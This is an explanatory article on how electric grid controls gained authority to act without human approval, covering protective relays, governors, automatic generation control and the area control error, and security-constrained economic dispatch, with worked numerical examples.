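# From advisory tools to automatic authority in electric grid operations

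## What does it mean for a grid control to act without approval?

An electric grid is the network of power stations, high-voltage lines and substations that supplies people with electricity. Operators run it around the clock from control rooms, alongside automatic controls that adjust generators and open circuit breakers without human approval. Some of these controls are older than the control rooms. Machine learning software arrived much later, and it mostly makes forecasts or recommendations, leaving a person to decide what to do. Whether it will one day act without approval, as the older controls do, depends partly on what that means on a grid and why people allowed it in the first place.

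### Balance, frequency and the loss of one element

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators have to deliver power at the moment customers use it. Operators can tell how well supply matches demand from the frequency of the alternating current. The current completes 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe, in pace with the large generators, which all turn in step across an interconnected grid. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for North America's grids, compares the grid to a water tank. Pumps fill the tank, customers drain it, and the water level represents the frequency.

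When a large power station fails, the other turbines take time to increase their output. *Widespread Loss of Communications in Grid Systems* (Guttromson, Donnelly and Trudnowski, 2018) explains that the missing power first comes from the spinning rotors, which slow down as they give up kinetic energy. A rough calculation shows how much time this allows. If the rotors hold kinetic energy E at frequency f, and the grid loses an amount of supply P, the frequency begins to fall at a rate of f × P / 2E. Suppose E is 400 gigawatt-seconds, a plausible figure for 100 gigawatts of conventional plant. Losing one gigawatt then lowers the frequency by 60 × 1 / 800, or 0.075 Hz, each second. With no other response, the grid would reach 59.1 Hz, where American substations typically start cutting off customers, in about 12 seconds. If it lost ten gigawatts, it would reach that level in just over one second.

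Low frequency can damage turbines, so power stations disconnect automatically if it drops too far. Each disconnection worsens the power shortage, which can turn a local failure into a blackout.

Engineers call the sudden loss of a generator, a line or some other element a contingency. Contingencies are routine on a large interconnection, where a generator trips somewhere on most days, so grid companies plan for them. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official inquiry into the 2003 blackout that cut off 50 million people, includes the "N-1 criterion" among its basic reliability concepts. The criterion requires operators to run the grid so that it stays in a reliable condition even if it loses a key element. Suppose two identical lines, each able to carry 1,000 megawatts, are the only route between a power station and a city. Short-term overload ratings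 aside, an operator who follows N-1 sends at most 1,000 megawatts over the pair, because either line may suddenly have to carry everything.

This is expensive because half the capacity in the example sits idle. But if the grid can ride through the first loss unaided, the operators have minutes to study the new situation and rearrange generation before a second loss. A grid company that wants to use the idle capacity has to give up some of that time, and something faster than a person must then act when the line fails.

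### The control room

PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, manages power flow for more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. According to PJM's *What Happens in the Control Room* (2026), its operators direct power producers to raise or lower output, watch the lines for overload, analyse what could go wrong next, and train for eight weeks a year. *Real-Time Grid Management*, a 2023 article in *IEEE Power & Energy Magazine*, describes a typical control room as having a supervisor's desk and other desks for monitoring transmission, talking to generating stations, coordinating switching with local distribution companies, and negotiating power exchanges with neighbours.

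Grid operation is divided among several formal roles. A balancing authority keeps generation matched to load and scheduled exchange in its own area; North America has about 100 such areas. A transmission operator runs the lines, and a reliability coordinator oversees a wider region. One organisation can hold more than one of these roles.

The operators' main instrument is the energy management system (EMS), the software that gathers measurements from the field, displays them and sends commands to equipment such as circuit breakers. Utilities had been building central control centres since the 1950s, and the 1965 blackout of the northeastern United States made an EMS a priority for all of them. According to PJM (2024), its EMS receives new measurements about every three seconds. About once a minute, a program called the state estimator combines them with a model of the network to produce a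 consistent picture, filling in what the sensors miss. Other programs use that picture to test the network against contingencies or to work out what each generator should produce.

Operators do not keep up with all of this even when events unfold slowly. A major disturbance can set off hundreds if not thousands of alarms, according to *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021). Operators need attention as well as time to approve an action, and in an emergency they run short of both.

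### Five degrees of authority

Guttromson and colleagues distinguish decision support, in which an operator uses electronic information to make a decision, from control, in which information affects the system's operation directly. This distinction is a good start but too coarse, because a person can have several roles in an automatic action.

| Degree of authority | What the person does | A familiar control | Time scale |
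|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Reads the output and decides whether to act | Contingency analysis | Minutes to hours |
| Action after approval | Approves each action before it reaches equipment | Economic dispatch with case approval | About five minutes |
| Action armed in advance | Switches on a planned response to a chosen event | Remedial action scheme | About a tenth of a second after the event |
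| Automatic action with override | Watches, and can change or suspend the control | Automatic generation control | Every few seconds |
| Automatic action too fast to override | Chooses the settings beforehand and reviews the result afterwards | Protective relay | Milliseconds |

Contingency analysis is advisory. The software removes lines and generators from its model of the grid, one at a time, and lists the losses that would overload other equipment. No equipment moves unless an operator reads the list and acts on it. Studies of the next day's reserves work the same way, but over hours.

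Dispatch software goes a step further, because it produces an instruction that needs only approval. In security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED), an optimisation finds the cheapest generator outputs that keep the grid within its limits. PJM (2020) taught its members a procedure in which the dispatcher approved a solution about every five minutes by pressing one of three buttons, for the base case, a version adjusted up or a version adjusted down. PJM's 2024 description still includes the approval step, and the new output levels go to the power stations about ten seconds after approval.

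With a remedial action scheme (RAS), a person approves a rule in advance, such as disconnecting certain generators if a particular line fails. Operators typically arm and disarm these schemes as conditions change, but an armed scheme acts without further approval when the event occurs. Automatic generation control (AGC) needs no approval for individual adjustments. It adjusts selected generators every few seconds to hold frequency and scheduled exchange, and an operator who dislikes the result can suspend it and take over. Guttromson and colleagues point out that people could do AGC's whole job by hand if companies hired more of them, so manual control is a real alternative.

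A protective relay acts too quickly for a person to approve its action first. It measures current and voltage on a piece of equipment and signals a circuit breaker to open when the readings indicate a fault, such as a short circuit. *Electricity Transmission System Research and Development* (Dagle and Schoenwald, 2021) reports that a modern relay takes about 5 milliseconds to make this determination, excluding delays that engineers add on purpose so that the relay nearest the fault trips first. Some newer designs need 2 milliseconds. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second just to react to a signal.

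A control's degree of authority doesn't depend on the physical act it performs. For example, when a balancing authority sees a power shortage coming, its staff may direct utilities to "shed load", which the U.S. Department of Energy explains as rolling blackouts. When frequency is already collapsing, the grid can't wait for an order, so relays in the substations also disconnect customers, but automatically.

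Speed rules out human approval only for the fastest controls. No one can approve a relay's trip in time, so the relay must act automatically or not at all. Five-minute dispatch leaves time for human approval, and so does AGC, though it would require more staff. For these slower controls, people choose to give the software authority for reasons of cost, accuracy or trust.

People still have a part in the actions a grid control takes "without approval." Engineers choose a relay's settings, test them against the faults they expect, and answer for them later. By approving the rule, they also approve every action the relay takes under it. This works as long as someone can predict what the rule will do.

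### Controls that never gave advice

Some controls moved from the top row of the table to the bottom, but protective relays, generator governors and underfrequency load shedding did not begin as devices that recommended actions to an operator.

The governor is the oldest such control. It senses a turbine's speed and lets in more steam or water when the turbine slows, much as cruise control opens the throttle when a car slows. Guttromson and colleagues describe an early twentieth-century grid with few electrical control systems, where mechanical governors already regulated the machines while a distant control centre telephoned dispatch orders to the power houses. Automatic control and human instruction therefore worked alongside each other, at different speeds.

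A governor follows a proportional rule called droop. The change in output, as a share of the generator's capacity, equals the change in frequency, as a share of 60 Hz, divided by the droop setting. With the common setting of 5 per cent, a governor responds to a fall of 0.1 Hz by raising output by 0.00167 / 0.05, or about 3.3 per cent of capacity, which is 20 megawatts for a 600-megawatt unit (ignoring the small band around 60 Hz in which governors do not respond). Because every governor applies the same kind of rule to the same frequency, hundreds of machines share the correction without communicating. Governors stop the fall, but AGC and the operators bring frequency back to 60 Hz over the following minutes.

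Underfrequency load shedding starts when the governors cannot stop the frequency from falling. Relays at each substation measure the frequency and disconnect blocks of customers in stages as it drops. According to Guttromson and colleagues, the stages typically run from 59.1 down to 58.3 Hz and can remove up to a quarter of all load. NERC's standard for these programmes, *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, includes "last resort system preservation" among their purposes. A relay that opens a feeder cuts off everyone on it, whether a hospital or a car park.

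Besides being fast, these controls each act on local measurements, so they keep working when communications fail. Dagle and Schoenwald expect that governors would keep a grid stable even if it lost all its frequency-control communications, though the risks would grow the longer the outage lasted. Each control also follows a rule short enough for an engineer to write down and check. Without immediate action, a short circuit destroys equipment and a frequency collapse ends in a blackout. An advisory stage would have been useless, because the damage would be done before anyone had read the advice.

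A simple automatic rule can still fail in an emergency it was not designed for. On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. A 49-member expert panel, in findings published by the association of European transmission operators (ENTSO-E, 2026), blamed a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators disconnecting. According to the timeline in the ENTSO-E (2026) press briefing, 928 megawatts of wind and solar plants in several Spanish provinces had disconnected by 12:33:17. Two seconds later the peninsula was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe, and at 12:33:21 its alternating-current links to France and Morocco disconnected. Automatic load shedding operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse, because it corrects a shortage of power and the underlying problem was excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers does not lower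 high voltage and can raise it further.

No operator could have approved anything useful within those four seconds, so the case is a weak argument for requiring human approval. But it does show the limit of approving a rule in advance. The people who set the load-shedding relays had approved a response to low frequency, and the relays carried it out.

### Where machine learning comes in

All the controls described so far follow rules or solve equations that engineers wrote. A learned model gets its behaviour from fitting data or from trial and error in a simulator, and its makers may be unable to predict what it will do in a situation its training did not cover. Grid companies first adopted such models for forecasting, where large records of weather and consumption exist and errors show up within hours. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT,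 also describes decision support systems that would give its operators real-time insights and recommendations so they could decide faster at critical moments.

NERC's 2024 white paper on machine learning in real-time operations distinguishes between active control, co-pilot and decision support. Decision support corresponds to advice in the table above. A co-pilot works alongside an operator who still makes the decision, so it is closest to action after approval. In active control, the model's output operates equipment. This would include both a model that makes small adjustments to generator output every few seconds while an operator watches and one that disconnects a city in a tenth of a second, although only the first leaves time for anyone to stop it.

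## How did automatic generation control gain authority over generators?

Unlike relays and governors, automatic generation control (AGC) had an advisory stage. For years, operators read a frequency meter and adjusted generator output by hand every few seconds. Utilities automated this job between the late 1920s and the early 1950s. They had workable equipment fairly early but took longer to agree on whose plant should adjust its output.

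### Frequency by hand and telephone

Early dispatchers kept the system stable with mechanical devices, telephones, hand-drawn charts and their own experience, according to *Calculating the Grid* (Cohn, Molzahn and Dhople, 2025), a history of computing in the power industry. A 1930 account in Water and Power Associates' *Early Load Dispatch* describes the Los Angeles dispatcher's office working 24 hours a day to hold the main high-voltage system at the proper voltage and frequency. The dispatcher gave orders, and someone at the power station changed the setting on a turbine's governor. The British engineers Romero and Palmer described a line joining two systems where the substation attendant could influence the flow only by telephoning the power station.

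Brandt (1953), in *Historical approach to speed and tie-line control*, recalled that until the late 1920s frequency errors of half a cycle were not at all uncommon, and nobody cared how they added up over time. Electric clocks gave people a reason to care. In 1915 the inventor Henry Warren ran a clock from Boston Edison's supply and found that it lost 10 to 15 minutes a day. According to IEEE Spectrum, he telephoned the power station to say that its frequency was off by about half a cycle, and the staff replied that their instruments were correct. Warren's estimate fits the time his clock lost, since a clock that receives 59.5 cycles a second instead of 60 loses 12 minutes a day.

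Automatic control needed instruments that could do more than display a number. *The way we were* (Cohn, 1988), a memoir by the control engineer Nathan Cohn, highlights a self-balancing recorder with a high-torque motor, a device for measuring kilowatts, and the synchronous clock motor. The recorder's motor was strong enough to close a switch as well as move a pen, and the switch could signal a generator to raise or lower its output.

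Cohn is a good witness to what followed, though hardly a neutral one, because he spent his career at Leeds & Northrup, which made the equipment. Some accounts place him at the wrong company. *AGC (Chapter 9 of W&W)*, a set of lecture notes from Iowa State University, credits AGC to a General Electric team under Cohn. But Bloor writes in *Nathan Cohn*, a memorial tribute for the National Academy of Engineering, that Cohn joined Leeds & Northrup in 1927 and stayed for 48 years, and Cohn (1965) thanks his associates there in *Automatic control of electric power*. General Electric had its own engineers working on the problem in the 1940s, which may explain the mistake.

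Lombard (1942) reported that operators at Consolidated Edison in New York could reduce swings in generator and tie-line load to negligible values by hand if every station had an accurate frequency reading. The frequency meter was in effect an advisory tool, and it worked well inside one company, where a single dispatching office could give orders to every plant.

### Which plant should regulate?

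Utilities connected their systems to share reserves and trade power. Because connected generators all run at the same frequency, operators could no longer tell from a low reading which utility was short of power.

One plant had to control frequency for the whole network, because automatic frequency controllers in every system would work against each other. If two controllers both try to hold exactly 60 Hz and their instruments differ slightly, one keeps raising output while the other keeps lowering it. *Electrical generating system*, an American patent from the 1930s, describes a network in which a master station controls frequency, while controllers at the other stations hold the flow on their tie lines (the lines between systems) at an agreed value. The master station then has to absorb the fluctuations of all the systems. If the other controllers regulate flow alone, they also cut off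 help to a neighbour that loses a generator. Extra power flows towards the neighbour at once, and the controllers reduce generation to restore the agreed flow. The patent's controllers also responded to frequency, which points to the eventual solution.

Practice stayed mixed through the 1940s. *Control of Load, Frequency, and Time of Interconnected Systems* (1945), by an engineer at Ontario's public power commission, reports operating experience with automatic frequency control on connected systems totalling 1,650 megawatts. In *Theoretical Approach to Speed and Tie Line Control*, Brandt (1947) described equipment that combined measurements of frequency and tie-line flow and could restore both "with a minimum of false moves". In *Interconnected system load-frequency control*, General Electric engineers Dimond and Lunge (1949) saw a trend away from frequency-only control, and added that tie-line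 control would be largely unnecessary if the lines had ample capacity and the regulating stations were well spread out. In 1953 Brandt still listed unsolved problems, and thought they needed more understanding and cooperation between the engineers involved.

The method that prevailed, tie-line bias control, was common practice by the 1950s, and in 1965 Cohn called it "universally accepted".

### The area control error

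Tie-line bias control divides an interconnection into areas, each of which may be one company or several that operate as one. Every area calculates its own area control error (ACE), the megawatt signal that tells it how far it is out of balance:

ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is the area's frequency bias, in megawatts per 0.1 Hz. It is an estimate of how much the area's governors and customers' equipment respond when frequency changes. By convention B is negative, because output rises when frequency falls. The 10 converts megawatts per 0.1 Hz into megawatts per hertz. (The version that NERC uses today also corrects for known metering errors.)

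Suppose an area with B = −80 should be exporting 500 megawatts at 60 Hz but is exporting 460 megawatts at 59.97 Hz.

ACE = (460 − 500) − 10 × (−80) × (59.97 − 60) = −40 − 24 = −64 MW

The area is 64 megawatts short. Neighbouring areas are supplying 40 of those through the tie lines, and the area's own response to low frequency is covering the other 24. AGC has to raise generation by the full 64, because both contributions shrink as frequency returns to normal.

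If the fault is instead in the neighbouring area, frequency again falls to 59.97 Hz, the first area's governors raise output by 24 megawatts, and its exports rise to 524 megawatts.

ACE = (524 − 500) − 10 × (−80) × (59.97 − 60) = 24 − 24 = 0

AGC does nothing, which is correct. The governors go on helping, and no controller tries to take the help back or add to it. If the neighbour's bias is about −133 megawatts per 0.1 Hz, its own response covers 40 megawatts. It imports the other 24, so its ACE is −24 − 40, or −64. The whole correction falls to the area that had the fault. The older methods fail this test:

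| Signal the controller uses | Shortage at home (460 MW, 59.97 Hz) | Shortage next door (524 MW, 59.97 Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency alone | Raises output | Raises output, though the fault is elsewhere |
| Tie-line flow alone | Raises output by 40 MW, which is 24 too few | Cuts output by 24 MW and withdraws the help |
| Tie-line bias | Raises output by 64 MW | Leaves output alone |

The tie-line bias formula settled the dispute over who should regulate, because it let every area regulate at once. Each area needs only its own tie-line meters, a frequency reading and two schedules agreed in advance. A utility could automate its plants without giving a neighbour any control over them, and without having to correct the neighbour's errors beyond the brief help its governors would have given anyway. The historian Julie Cohn drew on the papers of her father, Nathan Cohn, for *The Grid*. Her earlier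 dissertation, *Biography of a Technology* (Cohn, 2013), describes the North American grid as a single machine under "shared management and divided authority", an arrangement that tie-line bias control suits unusually well.

According to Cohn, by 1965 all 88 areas of the largest American interconnection, which included more than 150 utilities, had automatic generation control equipment. The areas ran in step without a central controller, although voluntary committees agreed on settings and checked performance. Cohn still wanted faster response in some areas and better telemetry.

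His article appeared in November 1965. On the 9th of that month, as Cohn and colleagues recount, a relay near Niagara Falls tripped unexpectedly and started the Northeast blackout. AGC works over minutes, so it could not have stopped so fast a cascade. AGC kept its authority in the computerised control centres that followed.

### From the meter to the turbine

An AGC command begins as a set of meter readings. Telemetry channels send the measured flow on each tie line to the control centre, where a computer adds the flows, compares the total with the schedule and calculates ACE. In 1965 the computer was usually an analog machine. NERC's current standard requires new data at least every six seconds.

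Raw ACE fluctuates too much to send to a power station. Customers constantly switch equipment on and off, and many of these changes cancel out before a steam turbine could respond to them. Responding to every change would needlessly wear out a generator's valves. AGC software therefore smooths the signal and usually ignores very small errors.

Automatic generation control then turns the error into a correction. *On Area Control Errors, Area Injection Errors, and Textbook Automatic Generation Control* (Simpson-Porco, 2020) gives the standard form, in which the total correction η, in megawatts, changes at a rate of −ACE / τ. The time constant τ is 80 seconds in the paper's simulations. With that value, a steady ACE of −64 megawatts adds 0.8 megawatts of correction each second, or 3.2 in a four-second cycle. The correction keeps growing until ACE reaches zero, whereas a governor's proportional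 response leaves some of the error.

AGC then divides the correction among generators by participation factors, which add up to one. If three units have factors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their shares of the 3.2-megawatt correction are 1.6, 0.96 and 0.64 megawatts. Each unit adds its share to a starting level set by an economic calculation. The plant's controls receive the new target, or a "raise" or "lower" pulse, and adjust the governor's setting. The unit's output changes, and the tie-line meters measure the effect in time for a later cycle.

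By late 1964, American Electric Power was automatically controlling 38 principal generators from one building in Canton, Ohio. According to Cohn, the commands travelled by microwave directly to the units.

### What AGC may not do

Engineers gave AGC this authority within tight limits. The plant controls in Cohn's survey restricted a unit's output range and how quickly its output could change. They also cut output automatically if the plant lost a major piece of auxiliary equipment.

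Suppose the speed limit lets a unit change its output by 5 megawatts a minute. In four seconds it can move only a third of a megawatt, so it can't deliver the 1.6 megawatts in the example in that time. Three such units need more than four minutes to supply the missing 64 megawatts. The limit also slows the effect of mistakes. If a faulty signal orders the unit to its maximum, its output is off by 5 megawatts after a minute, and an operator has a fair chance of noticing.

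Bad measurements are a more serious danger, because AGC will try to correct an error that doesn't exist. If a meter on a tie line exporting 200 megawatts suddenly reads zero, ACE drops by 200 megawatts and AGC starts raising generation. The software therefore checks whether readings are plausible and recent. It can switch to a backup meter or hold the last good value for a short time, and it suspends control if neither works. Suspension is fairly safe because generators stay near their last setting, governors keep working, and operators can telephone instructions as their predecessors did. NERC requires the control system to flag missing or invalid data for operators. A balancing authority that cannot calculate ACE for more than 30 minutes must notify its reliability coordinator.

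Cohn explains that early digital systems could also fall back on an analog console. When the digital computer was out of service, the console kept regulating the area while following an economic schedule that people had entered by hand.

Operators at the power station can also switch a unit from remote to local control if, say, its boiler has a problem, and AGC then divides the adjustments among the remaining units. This protects the equipment but makes the grid less predictable. The National Academies' *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) notes that plant operators can choose among several control modes, some of which override or limit the unit's response to frequency. It also says that AGC or operator action often takes tens of minutes to restore frequency after a large disturbance.

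These limits only partly explain why utilities trusted AGC. The utilities that ran AGC in 1965 were much less sure about letting computers start up and shut down power stations. One pioneer of plant automation told Cohn that it had "retrogressed somewhat" from fully automatic start-up and now let operators do most of the switching. Another user was two years late with computer-controlled start-up at one plant and had been unable to prove that the savings covered the cost. Start-up required long programs, many reliable sensors and detailed knowledge of each plant. AGC, by contrast, had one error signal and made small, reversible changes, and anyone in the control room could see within minutes whether it was working.

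### Keeping score

NERC doesn't expect an ACE of zero. Until the late 1990s its criteria required ACE to cross zero at least once in every ten minutes, which could make an area move its generators even when its error was helping everyone else. The current measure, Control Performance Standard 1 (CPS1), takes account of the frequency at the time. For each minute it multiplies two numbers:

(ACE / −10B) × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

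The product is positive when the area's error pushes frequency further from its scheduled value and negative when the error pushes it back. NERC averages the products over 12 months and divides the average by the square of the interconnection's target (the target is 0.018 Hz in the East). The area's score is 2 minus the result, expressed as a percentage, and must be at least 100 per cent.

In the first ACE example, the minute's product is (−64 / 800) × (−0.03), or 0.0024. Dividing by 0.018 squared gives 7.4, so that minute would score about −540 per cent. When the fault is in a neighbouring area, the home area's ACE is zero and it scores 200 per cent, so good minutes over a year can offset some very bad ones.

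A second standard addresses persistent errors by setting a limit on ACE that an area may not exceed for more than 30 minutes in a row. The limit tightens as frequency moves away from 60 Hz. At 59.97 Hz, the limit for the example area is about −78 megawatts, so an ACE of −64 is acceptable. At 59.96 Hz, the limit tightens to about −58, and the area has 30 minutes to bring the same ACE back within it.

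Poor scores can lead to penalties from NERC. *AGC (Chapter 9 of W&W)* lists these penalties first among its reasons to keep frequency from drifting, ahead of damage to turbine blades.

### How AGC has failed

Losing AGC for a short time usually does little harm. On 14 August 2003, the Ohio utility FirstEnergy lost it twice, for about 15 minutes each time, when the computers running it failed. The official inquiry into that day's blackout found no evidence that this contributed. The failure of the alarm software in the same control room was far more damaging, because operators did not know they were missing alarms.

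Wrong data can be worse than no AGC. In January 2019, readings from several lines between Germany and Austria froze, and a controller kept using the old values. Continental Europe's frequency ran slightly low for a long period. On the evening of 10 January, a routine dip lowered it further, to about 49.8 Hz, the largest deviation since 2006. France had to interrupt industrial customers who had agreed to be cut off in such cases.

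The ACE formula explains why the other areas did not repair the error. Return to the two areas above, and suppose that the first area's controller overstates its exports by 32 megawatts. AGC cuts generation until the calculated ACE is zero. The system can then settle at 59.985 Hz with the first area sending out 20 megawatts less than it should and the neighbour sending out 20 more. Both areas calculate an ACE of zero:

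- First area: −20 + 32 − 800 × 0.015 = 0
- Neighbour: 20 − 1,333 × 0.015 = 0

If neighbouring areas measure the same tie line with separate meters that disagree, frequency can settle low enough that electric clocks lose about 22 seconds a day, and neither area's controller acts to correct it. Neighbours therefore use a common meter for each tie line. If that meter is wrong, the errors it introduces into the two areas' calculations cancel and frequency still returns to 60 Hz, but the power exchange stays off schedule.

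An area can also have good data and fail to act on it, since ACE shows which area owes power but doesn't force anyone to generate it. From mid-January to early March 2018, a political dispute between Serbia and Kosovo left part of their shared control area short of power, and nobody made up the difference. Europe's frequency averaged about 49.996 Hz over the period, and clocks that kept time from the mains fell almost six minutes behind.

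### Is ACE still the right signal?

The formula depends on the frequency bias, B, which is hard to estimate because an area's true response changes with the season, the mix of customers' equipment and the size of the disturbance. In North America, some balancing authorities set B from peak load instead of estimating it. According to a NERC report cited by Simpson-Porco, this makes B in the Eastern Interconnection roughly twice what it should be.

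In the worked example, if B is set to −160 while the true response is still 80 megawatts per 0.1 Hz, the fault in the neighboring area gives an ACE of 24 − 48, or −24 megawatts. AGC raises generation for another area's shortage and has to lower it again later. A bias that is too small is arguably worse, since AGC would then withdraw some of the governors' help. Engineers have disagreed for decades about the best setting. In *Optimum Megawatt-Frequency Control of Multiarea Electric Energy Systems*, Elgerd and Fosha (1970) challenged the recommendation to match the bias to the natural response, and calculated that a lower bias would give better control and wider stability margins.

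Another problem is that many governors ignore small changes in frequency. Simpson-Porco simulates a deadband of 0.036 Hz. Governors with this deadband would not respond at 59.97 Hz, but the formula would still count their usual share.

His alternative, the area injection error, replaces most of the estimate with measurements of each generator's output. He tested it on a simulated system with two areas and four generators, adding 60 megawatts of load to one area and later to the other. With the bias set correctly, both methods kept the areas' responses separate. With the bias doubled, each area reacted to the other's disturbance under ACE but not under the new signal. With the deadband, the improvement was slight.

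These results come from simulations of a very small grid, and ACE is hard to displace because it can return frequency and exports to schedule even when the bias is wrong. The generators move indirectly to their final outputs, but the result is the same if the meters and schedules are right and every area brings its ACE to zero. The alternative also needs a trustworthy output reading from every generator that responds to frequency, including those that AGC does not control, while ACE needs only tie-line and frequency measurements.

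## How did economic and security-constrained dispatch become automatic?

AGC corrects errors around a starting level for each generator. Economic dispatch calculates those levels to minimize cost. Utilities connected a simple version of it to AGC in the 1950s and 1960s. A newer version, security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED), also allows for the sudden loss of a line. The large American grid operators run SCED about every five minutes, but they differ on whether a person should approve the results before they go to power stations.

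### Equal incremental cost

Early dispatchers often loaded their most efficient generator to its maximum before turning to the next. This wasted fuel, because the cost of one more megawatt-hour from a generator (its incremental cost) usually rises with its output. By the 1930s engineers knew it was better to run all the generators at the same incremental cost, except those that had reached a limit.

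Suppose generator A's next megawatt-hour costs 16 + 0.02 × A dollars when it is producing A megawatts, generator B's next megawatt-hour costs 20 + 0.04 × B dollars when it is producing B megawatts, and customers need 500 megawatts. At A = 300 and B = 200, the next megawatt-hour costs $22 from A and $28 from B, so moving one megawatt from B to A saves about $6 an hour. Moving more output to A keeps saving money until A = 400 and B = 100, where the next megawatt-hour costs $24 from either generator.

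Dispatchers applied the rule with printed tables and slide rules that carried each generator's cost curve. They picked a trial cost, added up the outputs that matched it, and adjusted the cost until the total equalled the load. Then they telephoned the schedule to the power stations.

Losses in the lines complicated the arithmetic. If a tenth of any extra power from a distant plant turns into heat on the way, an incremental cost of $18 at the plant becomes 18 / 0.9, or $20, by the time the power arrives. The loss depends on the output of all the other plants, so a slide rule alone could not handle it. In the mid-1950s American Electric Power paired its slide rule with an analogue computer that calculated the loss corrections. Leon Kirchmayer, an engineer at General Electric, set out the full method in his 1958 textbook *Economic Operation of Power Systems*. During the following decade, utilities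 moved the calculation to digital computers and fed the results to AGC as its starting levels, or base points.

Utilities took little risk by letting a computer handle economic dispatch. A mistake in a cost curve wasted fuel, but the generators' outputs still added up to the load, and automatic generation control (AGC) corrected any remaining difference.

### Adding the network

The equal-cost rule treats the grid as if every plant and customer were in the same place. On a real network, the cheapest schedule may overload a line or leave it one failure away from an overload. Dispatchers dealt with this by hand, using limits that engineers had calculated in advance for typical conditions.

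After the 1965 blackout, engineers wanted to check the grid's actual conditions. In 1967 Tomas Dy Liacco, of the Cleveland Electric Illuminating Company, proposed a control system that distinguished between normal, emergency and restorative states. Even in the normal state, a computer would keep running contingency analysis (also called security analysis). This analysis must start from an accurate picture of the grid.

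In 1970, Fred Schweppe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced state estimation, a method for finding the flows that best fit all the meter readings at once. Suppose meters show 100 and 60 megawatts entering a substation on two lines and 130 leaving on a third. Ignoring losses, at least one reading must be wrong, because the power entering should equal the power leaving. If the meters are equally reliable, the estimate with the smallest total squared error is 90 and 50 megawatts entering and 140 leaving. With more meters nearby, the estimator can often identify the faulty one.

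Contingency analysis grew into a very large calculation. *Enhanced Energy Management System with Corrective Transmission Switching Strategy* (Li and Hedman, 2018) reports that MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, simulated more than 11,500 contingencies every four minutes, and PJM about 6,000 every minute. Contingency analysis leaves operators to work out which generators to move and by how much. Security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED) does that for them by including the possible overloads in the cost calculation.

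### SCED as an optimisation

Let P be a generator's output in megawatts and c its price per megawatt-hour. SCED minimises the total cost, c₁P₁ + c₂P₂ + …, subject to four kinds of limit:

- Power balance: P₁ + P₂ + … = load plus losses.
- Generator limits: Pmin ≤ P ≤ Pmax for each generator, which also can't change its output faster than its equipment allows.
- Line limits: −Fmax ≤ F ≤ Fmax, where F is the flow on a line.
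- Post-contingency line limits: −Emax ≤ F + dG ≤ Emax, for each line and each contingency.

In the last limit, G is the flow on a line that might fail, d is the share of that flow that would shift to the surviving line, and Emax is the most the surviving line may carry after the failure. The software calculates F and G from shift factors, which give the fraction of a plant's extra output that travels over a particular line.

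For example, a city might need 250 megawatts. A remote plant offers power at $20 a megawatt-hour over two equal lines that can carry 150 megawatts each, and a plant in the city offers it at $40. Without the post-contingency limit, the remote plant supplies all the power, which costs $5,000 an hour. Each line carries 125 megawatts, which is within its rating. But if either line fails, all 250 megawatts move to the other, 100 more than it can carry.

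Here d is 1, because the surviving line would pick up the whole flow. With the limit in place, the remote plant can therefore send at most 150 megawatts in total, and the city plant must produce the other 100.

| Rule | Remote plant | City plant | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore contingencies | 250 MW | 0 MW | $5,000 |
| Survive the loss of a line with no change in output | 150 MW | 100 MW | $7,000 |
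| Survive it by changing output quickly afterwards | 200 MW | 50 MW | $6,000 |

The third row assumes that a line can carry 200 megawatts for a short time and that the city plant can raise its output by 50 megawatts before that time runs out. Engineers call this corrective dispatch, and they call the approach in the second row preventive dispatch. According to Part I of the same study, grid operators typically choose preventive dispatch for reliability. In the example, they pay $1,000 an hour so that they don't have to rely on the plant responding in time.

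The quality of SCED's solution depends on its model of the network. The exact equations for alternating current are too hard to solve reliably in the time available, so SCED uses a linear approximation. Li and Hedman tested five versions of it on a simulated grid of 179 substations and other connection points, where the loss of one line would overload its neighbour by 242 megavolt-amperes (the unit for line ratings). They then used the full equations to check the five solutions, each of which was optimal for the version that produced it. The cheapest, at $49,862 an hour, still left an overload of 37 megavolt-amperes. The most expensive cost only $307 an hour more and reduced the overload to 1.5.

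### Markets every five minutes

From the late 1990s, American grid operators used SCED to run markets as well as networks. They did not own the power stations, so the stations' owners submitted offers, which replaced the utilities' cost curves. The incremental cost also became a price. In the example, the next megawatt-hour costs $40 in the city and $20 at the remote plant, and the $20 difference is the marginal cost of the line limit. PJM introduced location-based prices in 1998, MISO in 2005 and ERCOT in 2010.

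The markets gave dispatchers more decisions than they could easily handle by telephone. MISO at first left wind farms out of its automatic dispatch. MISO told EPRI Journal (2015), the magazine of the Electric Power Research Institute, that its operators had been spending nearly all day working out which farms to hold back and by how much, and calling them. From 2011, wind farms could submit forecasts and offers to the software like other generators.

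### From data to base points

At PJM, a dispatch cycle starts eight to ten minutes before the new outputs should take effect. The inputs, listed in the training presentation *Education* (Shah, 2024), include the latest state estimate, each plant's offer and operating limits, forecasts of load and wind, scheduled exchanges with neighbours, and adjustments that the dispatchers enter themselves. A neural network was already producing the load forecast in 2021 (Baizman, 2021, *5 Minute Dispatch and Pricing Review Long Term SCED Changes*).

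The software next calculates how much each generator will be producing in five minutes. In Shah's example, a unit is producing 60 megawatts, can change its output by 2 megawatts a minute, and has an earlier instruction to go to 70. It can reach 70 in five minutes, so the software takes that as the starting point and may set the next base point anywhere from 60 to 80.

PJM solves several versions of the problem, each with a different adjustment to the load forecast. In 2024 it solved five, which took about a minute and a half and left the dispatcher about two minutes for review. After the dispatcher approves a solution, the plants receive their base points and have five minutes to reach them, while AGC handles the fluctuations in between. If the dispatcher approves nothing, the previous instructions stay in force. A separate program calculates prices from the approved solution.

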